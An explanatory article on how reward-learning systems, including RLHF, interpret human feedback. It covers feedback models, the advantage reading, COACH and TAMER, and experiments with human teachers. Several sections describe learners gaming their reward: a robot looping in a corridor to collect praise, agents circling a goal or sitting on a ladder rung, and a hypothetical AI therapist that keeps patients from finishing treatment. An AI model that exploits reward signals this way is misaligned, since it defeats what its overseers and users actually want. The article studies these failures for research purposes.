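# Misreading what human feedback means in reward learning

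## What a learner assumes when it receives feedback

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from how they respond to its behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down beforehand. The field exists because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a tidy house or a helpful answer, and a system that optimises a rough formula often finds behaviour that scores well but is useless. People can usually still tell good behaviour from bad when they see it, so researchers build systems that learn when people press a button, push a robot's arm out of the way, switch a machine off or pick the better of two video clips.

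Early systems of this kind, in the 2000s, took scores or button presses from people who interacted with them. The best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward function to people's judgements and then train a chatbot to score well on it. The learner is the robot, agent or model that changes its behaviour in response to feedback. A teacher gives feedback while watching the learner act, and an annotator labels stored outputs.

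A person who gives feedback by pressing a button does not state a wish outright. The press can affect the learner's behaviour only once the learner assumes something about how a person's wishes produce presses. That assumption is its feedback model. A designer usually builds it in, sometimes without noticing that there was a choice to make. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warned in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot with the wrong model of the human might infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

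### Rewards, values and advantages

Most of this work uses the framework of reinforcement learning, which cuts a task into steps. At each step the learner is in some situation, or state, $s$, and takes an action $a$, after which the world moves on to a new state. The learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $r_t$ is the number attached to the single step at time $t$. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the task:

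$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Many authors also multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The example below does not use discounting.

Three further quantities look ahead. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the learner follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if it first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have preferred, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Value is therefore the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference between the two, in the notation that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use:

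$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Put plainly, the advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation.

A delivery robot at a junction can take three routes to the customer, with returns of 2, 6 and 10. It takes the first route 99 times in 100 and the second once in 100. Its value at the junction is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 6 = 2.04, and the advantage of the second route is 6 − 2.04 = 3.96, or about 4. If the robot usually took the second route instead, the value at the junction would rise to about 6 and every advantage would fall. Optimal advantages are measured against the best possible policy, which always takes the third route, so none of them is above zero.

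| Route | Q-value | Advantage while the first route is the habit | Advantage while the second route is the habit | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Third | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the Q-values stay the same as the robot improves, but the advantages change. A teacher who bases her feedback on the advantage may therefore praise the second route early on and punish it later, without having changed her mind.

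### The feedback model as a probability

A feedback model is a probability, $P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wishes})$, that a person with given wishes will send a given signal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the probability that a person returns one particular label out of all the labels that the question allows. In practice, a signal depends on more than wishes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, make it depend on the state of the person (what she knows, how tired she is), of the interface and of the learner. Most feedback models leave out nearly all of these other factors.

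The learner has to run this probability backwards. It sees the signal and wants the wishes, and Bayes' rule gives the way back:

$$P(\text{wishes} \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wishes}) \times P(\text{wishes})$$

The last factor is how likely the learner thought each possible wish was before the signal arrived. The learner then gives more probability to wishes that made the signal likely and less to those that made it surprising. The signal changes the learner's beliefs only through its feedback model, so two learners with different feedback models can draw opposite conclusions from the same signal.

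To assign a probability to feedback, Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice. The designer has to name the options the person was choosing from, including unstated ones, and say which robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have done nothing. Hitting the switch stands for the robot halting where it is for the rest of the time, and doing nothing stands for the robot finishing what it had begun, so the press is evidence that halting has the higher return.

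For the choice itself the usual assumption is the logistic rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule. The probability of choosing option $c$ grows exponentially with the return $G(c)$ of the behaviour it stands for:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta G(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta G(c')}}, \qquad \text{and for two options} \qquad P(c_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(c_1) - G(c_2))}}$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. A teacher choosing between the routes worth 6 and 10 guesses at $\beta = 0$, so she picks the better one half the time. She picks it 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% at $\beta = 1$, and her error rate approaches zero as $\beta$ grows without limit. For any finite $\beta$ above 0, she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, which is roughly how people behave.

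The rule has respectable derivations. Kaufmann and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with random error that follows a Gumbel distribution, then picks the option that looks best. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the model that adds the fewest assumptions about someone whose choices are, on average, within a set margin of the best option. The rule is also convenient and still commonly used. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and off-switch presses.

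One weakness of the formula is that choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap in return. A careless teacher with a strong preference ($\beta = 0.5$, gap 4) is therefore just as likely to make each choice as a careful teacher whose preference is half as strong ($\beta = 1$, gap 2). Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ takes a calibration task whose reward the researchers already know, and most real tasks don't come with one.

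### One press, three readings

Back at the junction, the robot nearly always takes the first route. It tries the second, and the teacher presses "good".

Suppose the learner takes the press to mean that this step earns a reward of +1. It then has nothing to infer and only tries to collect as much reward as it can. If every estimate starts at zero, the second route now stands at 1 and the other two at 0, so the robot settles on the second. It may still take the third route by chance one day. The teacher would press "good" there as well, and the two routes would tie at 1, because every press counts the same and can't show the difference between 6 and 10. As long as the teacher keeps pressing for the second route, this learner has no reason to prefer the third. Engineers have built real systems on this reading. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*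 (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes one from 2011 that counted a positive signal as +0.5, a negative one as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not.

Now suppose the press means "this is the right route". MacGlashan and colleagues mention two algorithms, SABL and Policy Shaping, that treat feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind. Say the three routes start out equally likely to be right, and the feedback model assumes the teacher presses "good" nine times in ten on the right route and once in ten on a wrong one. After the press, the second route has probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. The third drops from 33% to 9%, although the robot has never taken it. If the feedback model allows the teacher no errors, the third route's probability drops to zero, and under Bayes' rule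 no later press can raise it again.

The remaining reading is "this is better than what you usually do". On the logistic rule, the probability of "good" then depends on the second route's advantage:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(\text{second}) - V)}}$$

If the learner thought the second route was equally likely to be 4 better or 4 worse than its habit, then with $\beta = 0.5$ a single press of "good" raises the probability of "4 better" from 50% to 88%. The formula doesn't include the third route's worth, so the learner's beliefs about that route don't change. As it shifts towards the second route, the robot's value at the junction rises to 6 and the second route's advantage falls to zero. When the robot next tries the third route, the advantage is 10 − 6 = 4, so the teacher will probably press "good" again and the robot will shift towards that route.

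So the robot learns to take the third route only if it reads feedback as "better than usual." MacGlashan and colleagues make the same argument in general form, with three actions of increasing value and a learner that starts on the worst. A trainer whose feedback reflects an action's advantage praises the middle action at first, then punishes it once the learner has mastered the best one. The researchers built an algorithm, COACH, on this argument and showed that it converges, but only to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. Reading feedback this way also doesn't make the robot explore, and if its policy gives the third route no chance, no feedback model will help.

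It also requires more of the teacher, who would have to know the learner's policy to give a true advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that in practice she estimates the policy by watching the learner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add that feedback about values or advantages requires a person who knows roughly what the best behaviour looks like, which limits how far a learner can surpass its teacher.

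A richer signal does not remove the problem. Suppose the teacher has a slider instead of a button and sends the advantage itself, which is +4 for the second route while the first is the habit. If the learner records this as the route's worth, switches to the second route, and then tries the third, it receives +4 again, since 10 − 6 is also 4, and the two routes tie once more. If the robot had tried the third route before changing its habit, the teacher would have sent +8. The value recorded for each route therefore depends on when the robot tried it.

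"Better than usual" is the right reading of "good" only when the teacher uses feedback that way. If she presses "good" only for the best route, a learner that assumes "better than usual" would keep taking detours after her feedback had identified that route. Zhang and colleagues report that, in experiments with artificial feedback, whether each algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind it assumed. Still, opinion has moved away from treating human feedback as an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the recognition that the two differ as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work. It extends the point to any signal that measures a learner against its own current competence.

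### Why more data does not fix a wrong reading

Teachers sometimes hit the wrong key, look away, or misjudge a corner. The logistic rule allows for such mistakes, and repeated feedback helps correct for them. Suppose the robot keeps its old habit while it collects a batch of feedback, and in ten tries of the second route the teacher presses "good" eight times and "bad" twice. On the better-than-usual reading, with the same two hypotheses and the same $\beta$ as before, each "good" multiplies the odds that the second route beats the first by about 7.4, and each "bad" divides them by the same amount. The net six "good" presses leave odds of roughly 160,000 to 1 in favor of the second route. The second route is in fact better, so the robot reaches the right conclusion despite the two mistakes.

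Suppose a learner that takes "good" to mean "the right route" receives the same kind of batch. After one press on the second route, it gives the third route a 1 in 11 chance of being the right one. After two presses the chance is 1 in 83, and after three it is 1 in 731. The teacher made no mistakes. She pressed "good" because the second route was an improvement, but each press made the learner more confident, wrongly, that it was the right route.

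Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, studied Bayesian learners whose set of hypotheses does not contain the truth. As data accumulate, the learner's probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. This holds if the set of hypotheses is not too complex, the starting probabilities give enough weight to the area around the closest one, and the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. A teacher who reacts to a changing learner violates the last condition, so the result fits stored batches of feedback better than live teaching. The closest hypothesis may also be far from the truth, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models (2022)* proves that even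 arbitrarily small errors in the assumed human model can produce large errors in the reward.

Mistakes about the form of the noise can be fairly harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart also show that someone who fits a curve to data assuming bell-shaped errors will still find the right curve when the errors have another shape. The mistake at the junction is different because it concerns what the signal is about.

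*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulates demonstrators who are still learning the task. In a small grid world, the learner assumed that the demonstrator followed a fixed logistic policy, when in fact the demonstrator was improving by trial and error. After 181 demonstrations, the learner gave the true reward a probability of just over 4%. Learners that modelled the demonstrator as improving did much better, even when they assumed the wrong value for a setting of the demonstrator's learning rule. When the true value was 0.5, learners that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

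A learner can misread feedback and still predict it correctly. The right-route learner predicts "good" whenever the robot takes the second route, and the teacher does press "good". On the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans made the general point that machine learning is good at matching the signals it observes but less useful for inferring the hidden quantities behind them. To tell two readings apart, a learner needs feedback that the two readings predict differently. Once the robot habitually takes the second route, a press on the third would provide this. The right-route learner expects "good" there about one time in ten, while the teacher will press it nearly nine times in ten. But a learner already sure of the second route has little reason to try the third.

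## Praise for progress treated as reward to be collected

At the junction, a learner that counted every "good" as +1 merely failed to tell a decent route from the best one. On a task with several steps, counting praise this way can keep the learner from ever finishing.

Treating human feedback as reward was a natural first reading, because reinforcement learning already had algorithms for collecting as much reward as possible, and a person with a button could supply it. Besides the 2011 system that counted silence as 0, Zhang and colleagues list systems from 2001 and 2010 that treated human feedback as the reward itself. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) describes two more. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built a learner that maximised the sum of a person's rewards and the task's own. Suay and Chernova then applied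 the idea to a physical robot that learned only from the person's rewards.

### A loop that pays better than finishing

Suppose a teacher is training a robot to walk along a corridor and through a door. She gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away from it. The task ends when the robot goes through the door. She means the numbers as "right" and "wrong", but the robot treats them as rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot is now one step from the door.

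If it takes that step, it earns 1 and the task is over. If it steps back and then forward again, it earns −0.5 now and 0.9 × 1 on the next step, which makes 0.4, and it is back where it was. It can repeat this as often as it likes. Each round trip takes two steps, so each is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before:

$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.81^2 + \dots = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.1$$

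The teacher praised every right step and scolded every wrong one. But stepping back and forth forever yields about twice as much reward as finishing, so the robot never goes through the door.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call this a positive reward cycle. It is a series of steps that brings the learner back to where it began, with discounted feedback $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$ along the way that adds up to more than zero:

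$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots + \gamma^n f_n > 0$$

A positive cycle doesn't always keep the learner from the goal, because finishing may be worth more. If the penalty for a step back were 0.8, each round trip would still be worth 0.1, but looping forever would be worth only about 0.5, less than the 1 for finishing, so the robot would finish. To make the robot finish in this corridor, the teacher has to punish a step back by more than 0.71 or give a reward of more than 2.1 for going through the door. With a discount factor of 0.8, the original loop is worth 0.83 and the robot finishes, but at 0.99 the loop is worth about 25, so a more far-sighted learner is easier to trap. Even with a time limit, a robot with three steps left would step back, step forward and only then finish, because that is worth 1.21 instead of 1.

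Hand-written rewards have caused the same problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

### Whether real teachers create such loops

The corridor teacher is invented, and a real one might see what was happening and adjust. In the mid-2000s, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, watched people train a simulated robot that learned by reinforcement learning. The teachers used the reward channel for guidance as well as feedback, and changed how they used it as they developed a mental model of the learner. *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, from the same project, also reports that untrained teachers were biased towards positive feedback. Both habits cause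 problems for a learner that collects rewards. A reward meant as "yes, do that next" gets credited to something the robot has already done, and generous praise makes it more likely that the robot can gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page reports that a learner designed around these habits learned faster.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to test whether people's feedback contains loops. A virtual dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top-right corner by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog should avoid. Teachers respond to each move on a sliding scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

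Teachers should avoid positive cycles if they expect the dog to maximise its rewards, but cycles do no harm if teachers expect it to take feedback as a signal that a move was right or wrong.

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each made by a different dog, that together covered every possible move on the grid. The researchers then added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that takes three correct steps and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

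When the researchers asked these teachers, 35 of the 39 expected a dog to prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. This is evidence against the defence that they thought a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it. Positive cycles were also about as common with physical feedback as with verbal feedback. In a follow-up with 80 people, Ho and colleagues labelled the scale with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits for half of them and with scolding and praise for the other half. At least one positive cycle appeared in the feedback of 36 out of 40 people in one group and 35 out of 40 in the other.

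The evidence that people do not teach with rewards to be maximised is stronger than the evidence for any one alternative. In the 2015 analysis, only one person's feedback suited a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling account predicts. Another 17 rewarded nearly any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing up and down. Ho and colleagues call this "state training" and acknowledge that neither of their accounts predicts it. They suggest that these teachers may be teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route.

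Judging isolated moves is not much like teaching, so in the second experiment 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had scripted the dog to improve whatever the teachers did. On the last day it walked the six-step circuit and collected +0.67 on average, with a positive total from 24 of the 37 teachers. The teachers had begun to cut their rewards as the dog improved. In a longer version, with 41 people and seven days of perfect performance before the circuit, the average fell to +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

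That result is the best evidence on the other side, since it suggests that teachers wean a learner off rewards if the lessons go on long enough. But the evidence is incomplete, because the teachers kept rewarding correct steps along the path, and the researchers tested only one circuit, so shorter loops may have survived.

A teacher who sees a learner exploit a loop might also fix it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train live learners for ten game days. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which moves were correct. Teachers got all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The others stayed on the path collecting praise. Teachers of the reward-maximising learners did not cut the rewards for path steps any more than other teachers did. Learners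 that planned ahead with a map of the grid received slightly larger rewards than those that learned by trial and error, and fewer of their teachers succeeded.

The reward-maximising learners could be taught. Simulated teachers who gave large rewards for entering the house and punished backward steps and garden tiles succeeded with all six algorithms. People didn't teach that way, at least not within ten short days. Two more rounds of 180 people each, one with dogs that never moved at random and one with children in place of dogs, showed the same gap between the two kinds of learner. All the participants were online workers teaching cartoon figures on nine tiles, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a robot in a kitchen. The direction of the result has held up well, though, and it fits a later finding by Sarin, Ho and colleagues in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that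 does the recipient no harm but sends a message to work as well as one that hurts.

### Choosing the action with the most predicted praise

If feedback is a comment on an action, a learner shouldn't add it up over time. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built this idea into TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". The learner fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts what signal $h$ the teacher would send for action $a$ in state $s$, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

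$$\hat{H} = \arg\min_{H} \sum_t \big[H(s_t,a_t) - h_t\big]^2, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

In the version Li and colleagues describe, the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. After each signal, the learner shifts the weights in proportion to the prediction error. Another component spreads late feedback over recent actions.

One step from the door, TAMER predicts +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it goes forward. It ignores the praise it could collect afterwards, so it has no incentive to go in loops. The method has also worked on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues report that a version with deep neural networks learned Atari bowling from the screen image and outplayed the people who had trained it.

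TAMER avoids the loop by leaving all the looking ahead to the teacher. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, because the learner considers only the next signal, one can read its predictions as estimates of the Q-values of the best policy. In other words, the teacher's "good" must already account for where the action leads. This has costs:

- A single reward at the door is useless to a TAMER robot ten steps away, because nothing carries the reward back to the earlier steps. The teacher has to comment on the steps in between.
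- If someone blocks the corridor, the predictions still point down it until the teacher corrects them. A learner that knew only that the door was worth reaching could plan a way round.
- A teacher who practises state training gives the same praise for walking either way along the path, so the predictions tie and TAMER has no reason to head for the house.

TAMER also assumes that an action earns the same praise however well the learner performs. In one test by MacGlashan and colleagues, this assumption led a robot to unlearn what it had learned.

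Knox and Stone later tried a version that does sum predicted feedback over time. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it needs a model of the environment and special treatment of how the task ends. The ending matters because no more praise can come after the learner goes through the door. Li and colleagues describe another difficulty with learners that plan by searching ahead from their current position. Such a learner updates only the states along its own path, and the teacher can't comment on places it never visits, so it may have to reach the goal to learn the predictions that would have led it there. Assuming that unvisited places are good would push it to explore, but the teacher would then see it wander and seem to ignore her.

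The researchers' solution was to show the learner one demonstration first. They tested it on a grid of 30 states where the best route takes 19 steps, with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. One of the researchers trained each version ten times until it found the best route, and even the far-sighted learners succeeded with or without the demonstration. But this trainer knew how the algorithm worked, and between 61% and 82% of the feedback was negative, which penalizes going in circles. An expert can evidently avoid creating loops, but the teachers in the dog experiments rewarded progress far more freely.

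### How small a mixture of means and ends does harm

Planning ahead is too useful to give up, and RLHF returns to it by training its policy on the total of the fitted reward. If the judgements behind that reward include some praise for progress, the fitted reward mixes ends (what the person wants for its own sake) with means (what she values because of where it leads). Marklund and colleagues show that even a little praise for progress can do serious harm, rather than merely speeding up learning.

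Their environment has three states. The learner spends most of its time in a waiting state with reward 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Success takes it to a stepping stone with reward −1, where it can stay or continue. Continuing takes it to the goal, where it earns a large reward $M$ and then returns to the waiting state. The learner tries to maximise its long-run average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to reach the stepping stone and stay there for ever at −1 per step.

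With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the fitted reward is correct everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is +5 instead of −1. Under the fitted reward, a circuit earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The learner therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

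To measure how far a reward mixes the two, Marklund and colleagues write the fitted reward $\hat{r}$, up to a change of scale and a constant, as

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, counting future rewards relative to that policy's average. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, runs from 0 for pure reward to 1 for pure value. They prove that for any $\beta$ above zero, the learner ends up stuck on the stepping stone if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof assumes $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, so for $\beta = 0.1$, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.03 and $M$ above 900.

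Those bounds are more demanding than they need to be. The paper also gives the exact condition for getting stuck, and working it through for a few cases gives the smallest share of value that does the harm:

| Chance per step of leaving the waiting state | Goal reward 10 | Goal reward 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% |

Below these shares, the learner keeps moving and behaves exactly as the person wants. Mixing 2% value into the reward is enough to ruin the behavior when the goal is highly rewarding but rarely within reach, while a learner that can return to the goal every few steps still behaves as intended when the reward is more than half value. According to Marklund and colleagues, this sensitivity requires that the most rewarding states be hard to revisit and that some state with high value but poor reward be easy to occupy repeatedly.

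They also show how a mixture might arise. Suppose a person compares pairs of single steps from the same state and chooses by where each step leads. A learner that assumes she is comparing immediate rewards will, with unlimited data covering all the states, recover the value function up to a constant. This corresponds to $\beta = 1$, which with $\epsilon = 0.01$ leaves the learner stuck whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. If she compares longer sequences, the learner recovers some of the true reward as well.

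Something like this happened in a 2018 study of Atari games that Marklund and colleagues discuss. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also give a more serious, hypothetical example, in which an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder learns from professional transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the system keeps asking for one-minute exercises and never builds up to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues concede that any decent provider would notice and patch this, but they expect another stepping stone to take its place.

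The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues think a learned reward in practice is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The harm also depends on which forward-looking quantity gets into the reward. If the fitted reward were exactly the optimal advantage, correct steps would earn 0 and every mistake would earn a negative reward, so no loop could earn a positive total and the best policy would remain the best. But Marklund and colleagues note that in experiments by Knox and others in 2024, learners trained on an approximation of the optimal advantage did poorly.

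## Praise that depends on how well the learner already performs

TAMER assumes that an action earns the same praise however well the learner performs. Several early experiments hinted that this is wrong, because teachers gave less feedback as training went on, but fatigue could also explain the decline. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise or punish the same step depending on what the learner had done before, a pattern that fatigue can't easily explain.

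### The same step, praised and punished

The researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without walking on green tiles. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long route around it, and a good dog took the shortest route around it. Participants then watched three runs and responded to every move on a slider from −50 (shock) to 50 (treats), with "do nothing" at zero, similar to the one in the dog experiments of Ho and colleagues.

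The dog ignored all of this feedback. In the first two runs it behaved according to its label, and in the third run every dog took the detour. Every participant therefore saw the same first step in that run, and the groups differed only in what they had heard and seen beforehand.

| First two runs | Third run, by comparison | Mean feedback on its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
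| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had watched a bad dog differed from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ reliably from each other. So the learner's history changes people's feedback. The evidence that people praise a middling step, on average, is weaker. The mean of 9.8 is so far below the median of 24 that some people must have punished the step even though it was an improvement. The researchers also used a one-sided test for this group, and the result (Z = 1.71) would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

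If one dog went through these stages in turn, a teacher who reacted as the groups did would send about +10 the first time it took the detour instead of crossing the green, and about −18 once the detour was its habit. A learner like TAMER that receives both signals equally often ends up predicting about −4 and treats the difference as noise. The right-route learner from the junction, which assumes that the teacher is correct nine times in ten, does no better, because one "good" multiplies the odds that the detour is right by nine and one "bad" divides them by nine, returning them to their starting value.

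Neither learner can represent the teacher's message that the detour is better than crossing the green but worse than some other option.

### Why the advantage changes sign

The advantage has this pattern built in, as the junction showed. The reason, which MacGlashan and colleagues derive formally, is easy to see once the advantage is rewritten as an average over the actions the learner might have taken instead:

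$$A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b)\big]$$

Each term compares action $a$ with an alternative $b$. As the learner adopts $a$, more of the weight falls on the comparison of $a$ with itself, which is zero, so praise fades. If the learner then switches to a better action, the weight shifts to alternatives that beat $a$, and the advantage becomes negative.

At the junction, where the routes return 2, 6 and 10, a robot that gradually improves would produce these numbers:

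| Robot's habits | Value at the junction | Advantage of second route | Advantage of third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% first, 10% second | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Half first, half second | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% first, 90% second | 5.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Half second, half third | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| 10% second, 90% third | 9.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

The second route's advantage changes sign when the value at the junction passes 6, which is what that route is worth.

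MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach trainers to give feedback in this pattern. Trainers learn to taper rewards for a behaviour as the animal adopts it, to match the size of a reward to the size of the improvement, and to reward a rough approximation at first and punish it later. Tapering also removes the need for separate training and use phases, because the trainer can stop giving feedback once the behaviour is right.

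### Where the fit is poor

The advantage doesn't fit the dog study very well, though. A dog that behaves exactly as before is doing no better or worse than usual, so its feedback should be about zero. It was −18.3, the harshest of the three cases. The dog whose performance had declined should have received the harshest feedback, but its mean was −10.8.

Those two groups fit better with a teacher who measures each step against the best possible behaviour. The instructions asked for the fastest route and the detour is slower, so such a teacher would punish it whatever the dog had done before. But the group that had watched a bad dog punished the step less than the others did, so neither account fits all the data. People who have just seen the dog trample the green seem to accept a detour, while people who have seen anything better seem to expect the shortest route.

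Perhaps teachers compare the learner with what they think it should be able to do by now, which is often a bit more than it currently does. Or they may have been irritated, because those who watched an alright dog had already commented on the same detour in two earlier runs and the dog hadn't responded. The study can't separate these explanations because it measured a single step after two scripted runs. It also can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of what people saw.

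### Learning without a critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the advantage reading. It starts from a standard family of reinforcement learning methods with two parts. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and after each step it computes how much better things went than expected:

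$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state the learner has just reached. With an accurate critic, $\delta$ equals the advantage of the action on average, and the actor uses it to make that action more or less likely. If a teacher already sends something like the advantage, the critic has no work left to do. COACH drops it and puts the teacher's feedback $f$ in its place:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

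An update goes like this:

1. The robot takes an action, choosing according to its policy's probabilities, and the teacher sends $f$.
2. The robot works out which change in its parameters would make that action more likely. This is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$.
3. It divides by the action's current probability. Otherwise, actions it already favours would gain simply because it takes them more often.
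4. It multiplies the result by $f$ and by a small step size $\alpha$, and changes its parameters by that amount. Positive feedback strengthens the action, negative feedback weakens it and zero changes nothing.

Suppose the robot at the junction takes the first route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Its value there is 2.6, so a teacher who sends the exact advantage gives +3.4 when the robot tries the second route. The policy turns a preference score for each route into probabilities by the logistic rule. With a step size of 0.1, the praise raises the second route's probability from 5% to 8.8%. The third route's also rises, from 5% to 6.3%, because nearly all of the drop in preference scores falls on the first route. The same praise lowered the third route's probability for the right-route learner.

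COACH also tolerates the dog study's odd result better than one might expect, because its update points in the right direction on average if the feedback equals $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ can be the learner's own value or any other benchmark that does not depend on the action. A demanding teacher whose benchmark at the junction is 8 would give feedback of −6, −2 and +2 for the three routes. She scolds the robot for trying the second route, but harder and far more often for the first, so on average it still moves towards the second and third.

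This only works if she applies the same benchmark to everything. If she tires of scolding the robot for its habitual first route and stops responding to it, that route gets 0 while the second still gets −2. The robot then learns to avoid the second route, even though it is better. Participants in the dog study had to respond to every move, so the study doesn't show whether real teachers are this consistent.

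### What happens when the feedback is of another kind

Before testing on a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by adding up rewards. The learners had to cross an eight-by-five grid to a goal worth +5 while avoiding a row of cells worth −1 each. Simulated teachers gave three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

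| Simulated teacher sends | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier steps |
| +1 for each correct action, plus the task's rewards | Avoided finishing, to keep collecting praise | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
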